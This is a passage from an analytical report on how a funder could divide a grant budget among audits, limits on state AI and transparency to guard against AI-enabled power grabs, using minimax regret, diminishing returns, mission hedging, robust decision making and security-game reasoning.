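At the best split, another dollar does equal good wherever it goes. The extra good from a dollar is proportional to *m*/√*x*, so the shares must be proportional to *m*². The first adviser's averages are 4.7, 5.4 and 4.8, whose squares are about 22, 29 and 23. The second's are 6.1, 3.8 and 4.8. This gives the following shares:

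| Option | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 30% | 50% |
| Limits on state AI | 39% | 19% |
| Transparency | 31% | 31% |

Both advisers give transparency nearly a third of the money, although neither would choose it if they could fund only one option. Its average is 4.8 under either set of beliefs, so their disagreement about companies and governments hardly changes its share. It gets nothing in the minimax-regret split.

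Diminishing returns also make the advisers' disagreement matter less. If every dollar does equal good, following the second adviser when the first is right yields 4.7 points instead of 5.4, a loss of 13 percent. The opposite mistake loses 38 percent. With square-root returns, using the wrong adviser's split loses about 3 percent either way. The board would probably do better to spend its time checking its grantees than arguing about who is more likely to seize power.

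How far this holds depends on the curve. The square root curve starts steeply, which implies that the first $100,000 buys a tenth of what the full $10 million would. If payoff instead grew with the share raised to the power 0.8, a curve closer to a straight line, the advisers would disagree much more. The first adviser would give limits on state AI about 49 percent and the second about 7 percent, while transparency's share would fall only from 27 to 22 percent. The curve could also start nearly flat if a project achieves little below some minimum size.

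The funder can combine this reason with a concern for regret. With square-root returns, the best allocation in any one scenario is itself a split, so the funder measures its regret against the result of that split. It then minimizes its largest regret by giving about 45 percent to audits, 28 percent to limits on state AI and 27 percent to transparency. Transparency got nothing in the 60/40 split partly because that calculation assumed each extra dollar spent on a safeguard does as much good as the last. A funder who doubts that assumption can more easily defend spending something on transparency than spending nothing.

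### Filling gaps in the field

Returns to audits diminish as total spending on them grows, and most of that spending may come from other funders. A funder that divides its own budget according to the ideal split for all funders combined could therefore add money to work that already has plenty.

Suppose other funders have already spent $24 million on audits, $8 million on limits on state AI and $8 million on transparency, and that the square-root curve applies to the field's total. If the first adviser is right, the funder should give nothing to audits, about $6.5 million to the limits and $3.5 million to transparency. The second adviser thinks more highly of audits but would add less than $1 million to them, because they already have nearly their ideal share. About $7.4 million would go to transparency and the rest to the limits. Taking other funders' grants into account has changed the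 advice more than switching advisers did.

This effect is stronger for smaller funders. In a field that spends $1 billion a year, a funder with $10 million would barely change the returns to any one option, so it could reasonably put everything into the largest gap. The field would be diversified even though the funder was not. Regret should also be assessed across the whole field. Trustees may feel worse about a failed grant of their own than about a gap that everyone left open, but people's protection from a coup depends on the field's combined effort.

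This works only if funders know one another's plans. If four funders with $10 million each see the same $6.5 million funding gap for limits on state AI and each fills it, they will give $26 million in total. They may also all give nothing, each assuming that another will pay. A shared list of planned grants would prevent most of these mistakes, and funders could agree on who leads in each area.

Funders should also share their reasons for rejecting proposals, since one enthusiastic funder can launch a harmful project. Suppose a proposal for state supervision would do harm, and each of five funders has an independent 10 percent chance of missing this. The chance that at least one pays for it is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵). A funder that hears why the other four declined is less likely to make the mistake.

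Having several funders still has advantages. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published under the foundation's former name, Open Philanthropy, argues that a broader base of donors would make the field more resilient and let it explore more research directions. A single dominant funder can easily coordinate its own grants, but the whole field is then exposed to its blind spots, and a project it rejects may find no other funding.

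### How funders divide their money

In its 2026 call for proposals, Longview Philanthropy set out to support a wide portfolio because it expects the field's current understanding to "prove incomplete and partly wrong". It listed twelve priority areas, in no order of importance. They fit the example's scenarios fairly well:

- Two mainly address a company grab: AI integrity (which includes secret loyalties) and the policies of AI companies.
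- Four mainly address a government grab: law-following AI, oversight of AI in government, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.
- Two address slow erosion: political economy and AI tools for citizens.
- One, building compute in democracies, addresses an autocracy that overtakes them.
- Three serve any scenario: foundational research, field-building and monitoring of what companies and governments are doing.

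Longview also wants each proposal to focus tightly on AI-enabled power concentration and address a specific mechanism or a defence against it. The diversity therefore comes more from many specialised grants, as in a hedged portfolio, than from measures that help everywhere. However, a list of areas does not determine how much money each one gets. If most of the strong applicants work on audits, a funder that judges every proposal on its own merits will fund mostly audit work. It could prevent this by setting rough shares for each area before reading the applications and departing from them only for a stated reason.

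The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* programme, which opened in 2024, offered up to $4 million and supported 13 projects, an average of at most about $308,000 each. The projects include the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' investigative journalism about AI developers' influence, a study of laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance, and work by the Institute for Security and Technology on how antitrust agencies should weigh national security. Formation Research received a grant to forecast the probability of different "lock-in" scenarios, in which power structures become fixed for a long time.

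The institute's initial goal was partly to find out who was working on the problem and how. Small, scattered grants suit that purpose, because a funder who doesn't know the field learns something from each one. They are a poorer guide to how to spend $10 million on protection, since a $300,000 project may be enough to map a problem but not to get an army to change its procurement rules.

Coefficient Giving has practised what it calls worldview diversification, committing substantial money to each of several broad outlooks, for example one that prioritises people alive today, one that gives more weight to animals and one that focuses on future generations. These outlooks differ in their values, so evidence about which grants work could not fully settle the disagreement. The funder's two advisers want the same thing and disagree only about facts, which in principle makes their problem easier.

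The funder could still use the method by giving each adviser $5 million to allocate. If each extra dollar spent on a safeguard does as much good as the last, the first adviser would fund limits on state AI and the second would fund audits, which produces the even split. That split's largest regret is 4.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the 60/40 split, but the advisers would not have to agree on any scores or probabilities. The method's weakness is that the result depends on which advisers take part. Adding a third adviser who shared the first one's views would move a sixth of the budget from audits to the limits.

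An even split among the options also has some theoretical support. *The 1/N investment strategy is optimal under high model ambiguity*, by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal, makes the case for investments, and *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a forum post, applies the argument to donations. When uncertainty about the right model is high and similar for every option, dividing the money equally comes close to maximising the lowest expected value. The post also concludes that if doing nothing is just as uncertain as the other options, it deserves no more than an equal share, which may help a hesitant board.

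In the running example, an equal three-way split would score about 5.3, 5.7 and 2.7 points across the scenarios, with a largest regret of 4.7. But it isn't clear that the options are similarly uncertain, because the score for transparency varies far less between scenarios than the score for audits. Equal shares also depend on how the funder lists the options. If the funder counted black-box and white-box audits separately, audits would get half the money instead of a third.

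### Money that rises and falls with AI shares

A funder with an endowment can also use its investments as part of the hedge. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, proposes "mission hedging", in which a foundation buys more shares than usual in the companies it opposes. A charity that fights lung cancer might invest heavily in tobacco. If smoking increases, tobacco shares will probably do well, and the charity will have more money when there are more smokers to help.

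In Roth Tran's model, the foundation invests first. Then an unexpected event changes both the value of its shares and the level of the harmful activity, and the foundation spends its wealth on reducing the activity. Shifting money from one asset to another changes the expected good the foundation can do through the difference in average returns and through the covariance between each asset's return and the value of an extra dollar to the foundation. The covariance captures whether an asset pays well when money is most useful.

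For example, suppose a harmful industry is equally likely to boom or slump, and each million dollars buys 2 points of protection in a boom and 1 in a slump. If the funder keeps its money in a safe account, it has $10 million either way, which buys 20 points in a boom and 10 in a slump, an average of 15. If it holds the industry's shares instead, it has $15 million in a boom and $5 million in a slump. That is still $10 million on average, but it buys 30 points in a boom and 5 in a slump, an average of 17.5.

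The gain disappears if an extra dollar does no more good in a boom. Roth Tran gives two conditions under which it can do more. Each further unit of harm may be worse than the last, as when developers destroy the final piece of a species' habitat. Or a given sum may remove a fixed fraction of the harm, as when an advertising campaign persuades a certain percentage of smokers to quit. The strategy suits only foundations with a narrow mission. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that it is "a specific strategy for specific foundations". According to the association's article, it would not suit a university, whose broad goals have little to do with oil companies.

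Buying AI shares would hedge against AI-enabled power concentration in only some of the scenarios. In slow erosion, AI companies grow rich and their shares probably rise, so the funder would have more money while there was still time to spend it. Shares might also rise before a company grab. In a government grab, however, the state might take over the companies and leave shareholders with little. If a foreign autocracy overtook the democracies, the democracies' AI companies could lose much of their value. Even if the shares rise, the funder must sell them and spend the money before anyone has taken power.

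Mission hedging is a doubtful strategy for AI risk more generally. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* modelled it for donors concerned with AI alignment and found that it usually looked worse than an ordinary efficient portfolio. It looked better when the hedging asset was very volatile and followed AI progress closely.

In a forum discussion of *AI stocks could crash*, one commenter also sees a conflict of interest, because donors with AI shares have reason to fund only work that leaves the companies' profits intact and to keep delaying the sale of their shares. A reply suggests holding the shares through a donor-advised fund or a private foundation. Donors then couldn't keep the profits, but how much they could give would still depend on the companies' success. The conflict matters more for power concentration than for most causes, because a corporate power grab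 would be led by someone at one of these companies.

Much of the money that could reach this field already depends on AI share prices, whether or not anyone intended a hedge. TechCrunch estimated Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $156 billion on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. Canelakes (2026) calculated in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that a lower share price had reduced them to about $144 billion by 23 November. That $12 billion fall is 1,200 times the example's whole budget. Both estimates exclude the founders' legally non-binding pledge to give away 80 percent of their own shares.

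Few of these commitments are available as cash yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only a small part of such a sum would go to safeguards against power concentration.

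Donors who hold a single company's shares take a large risk. *Most donors get risk wrong* cites a study by Hendrik Bessembinder, which found that most of about 26,000 American stocks since 1926 returned less over their lifetimes than one-month Treasury bills. When Anthropic staff had a chance to sell some shares in April 2026, so many kept theirs that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. Keeping the shares paid off, but it leaves grantees exposed to one company's fortunes.

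People disagree about whether a crash would come at a bad time for safety work. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum post about donors in the effective altruism movement, argues that AI shares would probably collapse if advanced AI went badly, just when donations were most needed. It also considers the opposite view, that a collapse would most likely mean AI had turned out less powerful than expected, so the field would need less money. For power concentration, the second view seems right about an ordinary market crash. But it would be wrong if a government seized the companies, since the shares might then be worthless because the danger had arrived.

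A funder whose money does not come from AI shares can therefore fill a gap by paying for work that AI-linked donors might find awkward, such as audits of companies whose shares those donors own, and by promising support that does not depend on the market. Before making a grant, it can also ask how much of the applicant's other income comes from AI wealth. Two organisations working on different scenarios are a weaker hedge than they appear if the same fall in share prices would close both.

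## Stress-testing the choice

The funder could put all its money into transparency, split it 60/40 between audits and limits on state AI, or spread it over all three. Each choice uses a payoff table based on guesses, so before committing, the funder can look for errors in the table that would change the grant.

Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for doing this. It grew out of an argument at RAND about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falklands, sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations gave insight, not predictions. RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics had asked the wrong question, because a model too poor to forecast a war might still help a commander decide which ships to take.

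### From a plan to the futures that break it

Conventional analysis settles the assumptions first and then calculates the best option. RDM starts with a plan that somebody already favours and searches for the conditions under which it fails. Two advisers who will never agree on the probability of a government grab may still agree on what would make a disclosure law useless. The procedure has five steps:

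1. Frame the decision. The people involved list their goals, the actions open to them, the uncertain factors outside their control, and the relationships that turn actions into results.
2. Run each option through many futures. A future is one complete set of values for the uncertain factors, and a computer model calculates how each option performs in it.
3. Find what the failures have in common.
4. Compare the trade-offs among options, including how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another option became the better choice.
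5. Redesign the options to cope with those conditions, then test them again.

RAND calls the list in the first step XLRM (*Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong). X stands for the uncertain factors, L for the policy levers, R for the relationships and M for the measures of success. For the funder, the levers are the grants and the measure is points of protection. The payoff table represents the relationships, for which most RDM studies use a simulation.

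The third step is scenario discovery. Scenarios written by hand often seem arbitrary or biased, as a university lecture, *Scenario discovery* (2025), points out. Scenario discovery instead derives them from simulations that have already been run. *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* (Bryant, 2009) describes algorithms that search the simulated futures for the sets of conditions that lead to unacceptable results, and those conditions become the scenarios.

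A common algorithm for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It looks for a "box", meaning a range for each of a few factors, that contains mostly failures. A good box has high density (most of the futures inside it are failures) and high coverage (most of all the failures fall inside it).

A small version of this test can be worked by hand. Suppose the funder doubts two of its scores. Transparency might score from 1 to 5 against a government grab, and audits from 8 to 12 against a company grab. If scores are whole numbers, there are 25 possible futures. Transparency fails in any future where its largest regret exceeds audits' largest regret, which is 6 in every future. This happens in the 13 futures where transparency scores below 3 against a government grab or audits score above 11 against a company grab.

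PRIM starts with all 25 futures in the box. It then repeatedly removes a thin slice from one edge, each time the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Here it first removes the five futures in which transparency scores 5, because only one of them is a failure.

| Transparency's score against a government grab | Failures in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
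| 1 to 5 | 13 of 25 | 52% | 100% |
| 1 to 4 | 12 of 20 | 60% | 92% |
| 1 to 3 | 11 of 15 | 73% | 85% |
| 1 or 2 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 77% |

Each cut raises the density but loses some coverage. Software can leave that trade-off to the user. TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for transport planners, offers a series of boxes to choose from. If the funder takes the last box and runs the algorithm again on the 15 futures outside it, the second box contains the three remaining failures. Audits score 12 in all three. Anyone could have spotted both patterns by eye because this example has only two factors, but that would not be possible with thirty.

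RDM has no decision rule of its own. Analysts often count the futures in which an option's regret stays below a tolerable level, which gives less weight to the worst case than minimax regret does.

### Rivers and reservoirs

Water agencies in the western United States have used robust decision making (RDM) to test their long-term plans. One of the largest studies covered the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states, with help from RAND, combined records of past river flows, climate projections, six forecasts of demand and two sets of operating rules into 23,508 futures. They simulated each future month by month to 2060.

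The analysis reduced thousands of failures to a condition that a water manager could remember. The lower basin is in trouble if the river's long-term flow averages less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averages less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so the danger did not depend on anyone's view of climate change.

The states then compared four packages of measures. When supply declined, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package built around environmental goals cost about $5 billion and protected the lake less well. The fourth contained only measures found in both the environmental package and one built for reliability. It held down costs and gave the states less to argue about, but had less potential to prevent shortages. Cross-cutting safeguards may have the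 same drawback, since every adviser can accept a measure that is not very effective against any particular threat.

A follow-up analysis found that if a severe decline in the river's flow was about 30 percent likely, probably none of the packages would be enough, and the basin would need new kinds of measures, such as water markets. A stress test can therefore show that every option on the list is too weak. The options in the funder's table seem most likely to be too weak against slow erosion, where none scores above 4.

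The method also works on a smaller scale. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) applied a simplified version to the El Dorado Irrigation District in California. According to the Stockholm Environment Institute, which also published the study, the district's plan was tested in just over 50 futures. In the eastern part of the district, the plan could fail in conditions only slightly drier than the historical record, even with the new supplies it counted on. More efficient water use in towns and more storage reduced some of the failures.

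*Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California tested its 2010 plan over many thousands of cases. The district later paid for a second study, on its 2015 plan, which RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* summarises. The second study suggests that the district found the method useful. It doesn't show that the district's decisions turned out better as a result, which would be hard to establish for any 25-year plan.

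These agencies had advantages the funder lacks. They had decades of flow measurements and working models of their reservoirs, and everyone could agree that an empty reservoir was a failure.

### When robust plans beat optimal ones

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust and conventional approaches in a simulation where people benefit from putting pollution into a lake, but beyond some unknown threshold the lake becomes choked with algae, perhaps permanently. The paper compares the strategy with the highest expected utility, a precautionary strategy, and three versions of robustness. The first version gives up some performance under the best-guess assumptions to become less sensitive to them. The second looks for strategies that are good enough over a wide range of futures, and the third tries to keep options open.

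The three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that robust strategies may be preferable to optimal ones if the uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options is rich enough. Lempert helped create RDM, and the lake model is simple, so the result is better evidence about when robustness can help than about how often it does.

The funder's uncertainty is surely deep, but three grants are hardly a rich set of options. Letting the funder split its money between them lowered its largest regret from 5 points to 3.6. Redesigning the grants might lower it further, which is a reason to take the fifth step of RDM seriously.

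*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, the climate paper, shows how much the choice of approach can matter. For each of 100 model structures, it calculates the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that structure were correct. It then tests each of the 100 resulting policies in all 100 structures and ranks the policies by their largest regret.

The winning policy eliminates net CO2 emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy that gives every structure equal probability and maximises expected welfare. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as high as 5°C. The winning policy therefore lowers the average by less than half a degree, and its main effect is to remove the extreme cases.

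Zero emissions in 2050 comes out best because emitting too much leads to more regret than emitting too little. When a policy emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than would have been best, the average regret is about four times as high as when it emits that much less, and the maximum regret is about fifteen times as high. Ranking policies by average regret instead of maximum regret also leads to zero emissions in 2050, so the result doesn't depend only on looking at the worst case.

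The result depends on which models are compared. The highest regrets come mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists disagree about whether it does. Few models of the cost of cutting emissions were available, so the paper may have left out futures in which rapid cuts are very expensive. Including them could narrow the gap between the two mistakes. None of the paper's policies can change as people learn more.

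The funder's own mistakes differ less in size. It loses 6 points if it funds audits and a government seizes power, and 9 if it funds limits on state AI and a company seizes power. These losses are based on guessed scores and differ by only 3 points, a factor of 1.5 rather than fifteen.

### Proposals and results for AI

Several writers have proposed robust decision making for AI policy without applying it. Mengesha's paper on the coordination gap, for example, suggests a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file plans for responding to them. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they didn't act as promised. The paper does not stress-test the registry or any other policy.

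*Rebooting AI Governance*, the second article in a two-part forum series, covers the technical design in more detail. It describes a simulation in which AI developers, regulators and the public each follow their own rules. An algorithm would search for combinations of policies that do well in the worst futures, then retest them in tens of thousands of others. The article presents this as a rough outline, and nobody had built either the model or Drescher's proposed software.

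Two papers from 2026 do have results. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which abilities a government would need in an AI crisis, such as shutting down a deployed model or coordinating with allies. They wrote scenarios for four kinds of danger, including power concentration, rated each ability in each scenario, and then ranked the abilities under several decision rules.

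Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If this ranking held up, a government could start work before agreeing on its attitude to risk. But one rule, which counted an ability only if it could stop the crisis by itself, gave a different result. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. Transparency has a similar profile to mobilising institutions in the funder's table, where it helps in every case but is never decisive.

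The pilot team rated only 13 of its 65 abilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. The team also found one power-concentration scenario in which no rated ability was indispensable. Either the list was incomplete, or an emergency response was unsuitable for that scenario. An emergency response would not suit slow erosion, for example, because at no point would anyone declare an emergency.

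*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A regulator must fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. It uses minimax regret, choosing the shares that minimize the largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. In the cases Gan tested, this shortfall is small unless safety research also makes the AI more capable.

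Gan also shows how people who disagree widely about risk could support the same policy. One policy takes computing power from customers and uses more of it for safety early on. It lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent if the chance at full speed is 75 percent, and to 14 percent if the chance at full speed is 25 percent. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested. The probabilities are judgements, and the catastrophe is humans losing control of AI, so the numbers do not apply to power concentration.

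None of this work tests grants against AI-enabled power grabs. The funder will have to do so itself, and can start by working through the payoff table by hand.

### If governments classify their AI use

The 5 points for transparency against a government power grab depend on outsiders being able to learn how the state is using AI. A government could classify that information, and military and intelligence agencies could easily justify doing so.

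Suppose classification lowers transparency's score against a government grab from 5 to *x*, and nothing else in the table changes. Transparency's regret is then 9 − *x* against a government grab and still 5 against a company grab. The largest regret for audits is 6, so transparency remains the minimax-regret choice among single options only if *x* is more than 3. At 3 it ties with audits, and below 3 audits become the minimax-regret choice.

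If the payoff from transparency fell in proportion to the share of government AI use that was secret, transparency could withstand secrecy of up to 40 percent. But plotters would use the secret part for their plot, so classifying only a tenth of government AI use could reduce the payoff to almost nothing if that tenth included the president's planning staff and the military robots.

How much this matters depends on the decision rule. Under maximin, transparency remains the best choice as long as *x* is above 1, which is the worst payoff for both audits and limits on state AI. With square-root returns, lowering *x* from 5 points to 3 cuts transparency's share of the budget from about 31 percent to 22 percent under the first adviser's beliefs and to 25 percent under the second's. Secrecy doesn't affect the 60/40 split, which includes no transparency.

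The funder could also redesign the grant. Part of the money could go towards a secure channel through which security-cleared legislators from each major party see the classified uses. That would leave less for disclosure by companies. The redesigned grant's largest regret would still be smaller than that of audits if it kept more than 4 points against a company grab and more than 3 against a government grab, so it could lose almost a point on the company side. It is less clear whether the legislators could act on what they learned. If the law forbade them to tell the public or a court, the channel might add very little.

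### Putting the autocracy back in

The funder set aside the scenario in which a foreign autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. Putting it back means scoring the three grants in a fourth column of the payoff table. It also brings back an option the table left out, which is to promote building data centres in several democracies.

The new scores, like the old ones, are illustrative. Audits get 2 points because the security that comes with them also makes it harder for foreign agents to tamper with models. Limits on state AI get −1 because they could slow a democracy's army while its rival has no such limits. Transparency gets 0 because a foreign government can read the disclosures too.

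| Option | Company grab | Government grab | Slow erosion | Autocracy overtakes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Limits on state AI | 1 | 9 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| Transparency | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Compute in democracies | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

Transparency's largest regret rises from 5 to 8, and the choice moves to audits.

The choice changes because the funder has added both the autocracy scenario and a compute option that works against an autocracy. If the funder had added only the scenario, the best available score against an autocracy would be the 2 for audits. Transparency would fall only 2 points short of that and would still win. Adding only the compute option would have changed nothing either, because transparency beats it in all three domestic scenarios.

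The funder should therefore ask whether it would fund compute in democracies. If not, it should drop the option, as it dropped state supervision, and the choice is again transparency. If it would, the choice depends on the score of 8. The choice is transparency if that score is below 6, audits if it is between 6 and 10, and compute if it is above 10.

The 60/40 split, which hedged only against the other three scenarios, also does badly against an autocracy. It earns 0.8 points (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1), 7.2 short of the best. This doubles its largest regret from 3.6, so the portfolio that looked safest is now worse than audits alone. The funder can reduce the largest regret to about 5.0 by adding compute. The best split is then about 41 percent for audits, 28 percent for limits on state AI and 31 percent for compute.

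For a funder that uses probabilities, the fourth scenario, the autocracy, could lead both advisers to choose the same grant. Suppose they give it the same probability and reduce their other probabilities in proportion. The first adviser, who preferred limits on state AI, switches to audits once the autocracy's probability passes about 19 percent and to compute at about 35 percent. The second prefers audits until about 42 percent. Between about 19 and 35 percent, both would choose audits, although they still disagree about companies and governments.

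### How a stress test can mislead

The payoff table is an invented model, but a larger model could be just as invented. David Robalino and Robert Lempert ran an early RDM study of climate policy with 1,611 futures. They kept only versions of their model that reproduced fifty years of economic history, and even those differed by up to a factor of ten in projected mid-century emissions. A simulation of AI-enabled coups would have no such history to reproduce, so its author could make almost any safeguard succeed by adjusting how quickly simulated soldiers or judges react. For now, trustees may find the table more useful than a simulation because they can check it themselves in an afternoon.

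Testing many futures can also make weak evidence look precise. In each of the 25 futures used for PRIM, the largest regret for audits is 6. If the funder will tolerate a regret of 6, audits pass in all 25 futures and transparency passes in 12. If it will tolerate only 5.5, audits pass in none and transparency in 6. No one can defend a half-point difference on a scale built from guesses. The funder would do better to report where the choice changes, for example at 3 points for transparency, and ask experts whether they expect a value above or below that. If their plausible range runs from 2 to 6, the question is still open, and it would be wrong to report transparency as robust.

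In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) ask whether the advice to choose a plan that does well enough in most futures implicitly relies on probabilities. Success in 90 percent of simulated futures is reassuring only if those futures are about equally worth worrying about. Users of robust decision making (RDM) can reply that they count futures to find weaknesses, not to rank plans. That reply works for the secrecy test, where the funder learns which score to investigate, but not for someone who cites the 90 percent as a reason to fund the plan.

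Safeguards that look independent may share a cause of failure. Audits and limits on state AI, for example, could fail together if both depend on the same legislature. A simulation that treats each safeguard's success as independent will miss this. If each fails 20 percent of the time, the simulation will show both failing in about 4 percent of futures, when the true figure could be as high as 20 percent. The funder can list what each grant needs to work, such as a functioning court or a company's consent, and then test a future in which one of those things is missing. Mengesha and colleagues found an extreme case in their scenarios about losing control of AI. Some required 12 of the 13 rated abilities at once, so a gap in any one of those 12 would defeat the response.

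Whoever picks the futures can decide the result, sometimes unintentionally. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once built its list of needed capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list leaned toward terrorism. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The 25 futures have the same problem. If audits had scored from 7 to 11 against a company grab instead of 8 to 12, transparency would have failed in 40 percent of futures rather than 52 percent, and its second weakness would have disappeared from the results.

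To limit this bias, Mengesha and colleagues fixed three yes-or-no features in advance and wrote a scenario for every combination, eight for each kind of danger. Someone still has to judge which features to use, but the method leaves a record that others can criticise. The funder could also pay someone who dislikes its preferred grant to look for a plausible future in which that grant fails. Robalino and Lempert used a search algorithm for the equivalent task. It ran for most of the time they spent writing up their study and found no plausible counterexample. A human critic could consider factors outside the model, which the funder would need to do to find a scenario like the missing autocracy.

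## When people change their plans in response to safeguards

The stress test used the same futures whatever the funder chose. That works for water planning, since a river does not run lower because an agency built too few reservoirs. But a company leader or president who wants power can find out which routes are guarded and take another. The advisers' probabilities for the two power grabs describe what plotters would do if the funder spent nothing, so the funder's grants could make those probabilities wrong.

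### Worst cases that somebody chooses

Savage's complaint that maximin is too pessimistic has less force when there is an opponent. Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's theory of games, with Nature as the opposing player, according to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*. Nature is not trying to hurt the funder, so the worst scenario on the list is only one possibility. But an opponent who gains what the funder loses will look for the funder's worst case and try to bring it about.

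Risks from chance and risks from an adversary call for different budgets. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide limited resources among several sites, assuming that the effect grows in proportion to the spending. If chance decides which site suffers, it is best to concentrate the money on the sites where it has the most impact. If an adversary decides, it is better to spread the money to limit the damage at the most vulnerable site. A funder facing an adversary therefore has a reason to hedge even if it doesn't mind variance and its advisers all agree.

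Computer scientists have used the same reasoning to schedule police patrols. In a security game, a defender with fewer guards than targets commits to a plan for placing them. The attacker studies the plan and then picks a target. If *c* is the chance that a target has a guard, the attacker can expect to gain

*c* × (gain if guarded) + (1 − *c*) × (gain if unguarded)

and will attack wherever this is highest. Suppose police can guard only one of two airport terminals at a time, and guards always stop an attack. An attack without guards would kill 200 people in the large terminal and 100 in the small one. If the police always guard the large terminal, the attacker goes to the small one and kills 100. If they guard the large one two thirds of the time, at random, the expected toll is about 67 in either terminal.

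Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using patrol plans of this kind in 2007. Attacks there are so rare that it was hard to tell whether the plans worked, as Perrault, Fang and colleagues acknowledge in *AI for Social Impact* (2020). Fare dodging on the Los Angeles Metro is much more common, so researchers ran a trial there, which Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (2014).

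Over 21 weekdays in 2013, pairs of officers on the Blue Line followed either a game-theoretic schedule or one in which every possible move was equally likely, without knowing which they had. They caught 15.52 people per half hour with the game-theoretic schedule and 9.55 with the random one. On eight of the ten random days, they overrode the schedule to go somewhere that looked more promising, so the random patrols had some help from human judgement.

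The trial is weaker evidence about outwitting an opponent than these figures suggest. Officers with game-theoretic schedules checked about 97 passengers per half hour, compared with 61 for the others. Both groups caught about 16 percent of the people they checked, so the gain came from sending officers where the passengers were. Delle Fave and colleagues note that riders had too little time to learn the patrols, and that there was no time to test a fixed patrol at the busiest stations. Such a patrol might have done just as well until riders noticed it.

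### One plotter and two routes

In the running example, suppose one plotter could attempt either a company grab or a government grab, and both would be equally likely to succeed if the funder did nothing. The plotter sees how the funder has divided its money, can switch routes freely and wants the least protected one. This version leaves out slow erosion because nobody chooses it.

If a share *a* of the budget goes to company audits and the rest to limits on state AI, protection is 1 + 9*a* points on the company route and 9 − 6*a* on the government route. The plotter takes whichever is lower, so the funder does best by making them equal:

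1 + 9*a* = 9 − 6*a*, which gives *a* = 8/15, or about 53 percent

| Allocation | Company grab | Government grab | Route the plotter takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits alone | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on state AI alone | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency alone | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 53% audits, 47% limits | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 60/40 split, which minimised regret, leaves 5.4 points on the government route, so it comes close.

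If the plotter tossed a coin instead, audits alone would average 6.5 points and the 53/47 split would average 5.8. The split scores 0.7 points lower than audits alone against a plotter who ignores the safeguards, but 2.8 points higher against one who responds to them.

The guarantee of 5.8 holds whether or not the plotter sees the allocation, since neither route has less. The funder can therefore publish its plan without helping the plotter. Airport police have to be unpredictable because an officer can stand in only one terminal at a time, but money can protect both routes at once. Randomness is more useful to the funder's auditors. If they can inspect only a few of a company's training runs, they should choose them at random and without notice, with the most important runs more likely to be chosen.

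The assumption of equal starting odds matters more. A plotter compares the chances of success that remain after the funder's grants, and these depend on how hard each route was to begin with. The funder should therefore aim to leave the routes equally dangerous. If a government grab started out 2 points more dangerous than a company grab, that means cutting the share for audits to 40 percent. Maximin's sensitivity to starting danger is correct here because the plotter also takes that danger into account, although it looked like a flaw when nobody was choosing the scenario.

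Diminishing returns also change the mixture. With the square-root curve, the best guarantee comes from giving about 41 percent to audits, 32 percent to limits on state AI and 27 percent to transparency.

Real plotters also make mistakes. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, designed US Coast Guard patrols in Boston on the assumption that attackers favour the better targets but do not always pick the best one. In simulations, these patrols did better against a range of plausible attackers than patrols designed for a perfectly rational one. A fallible plotter is a reason for the funder to move slightly more money into audits, which have the higher average.

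### After the metal detectors

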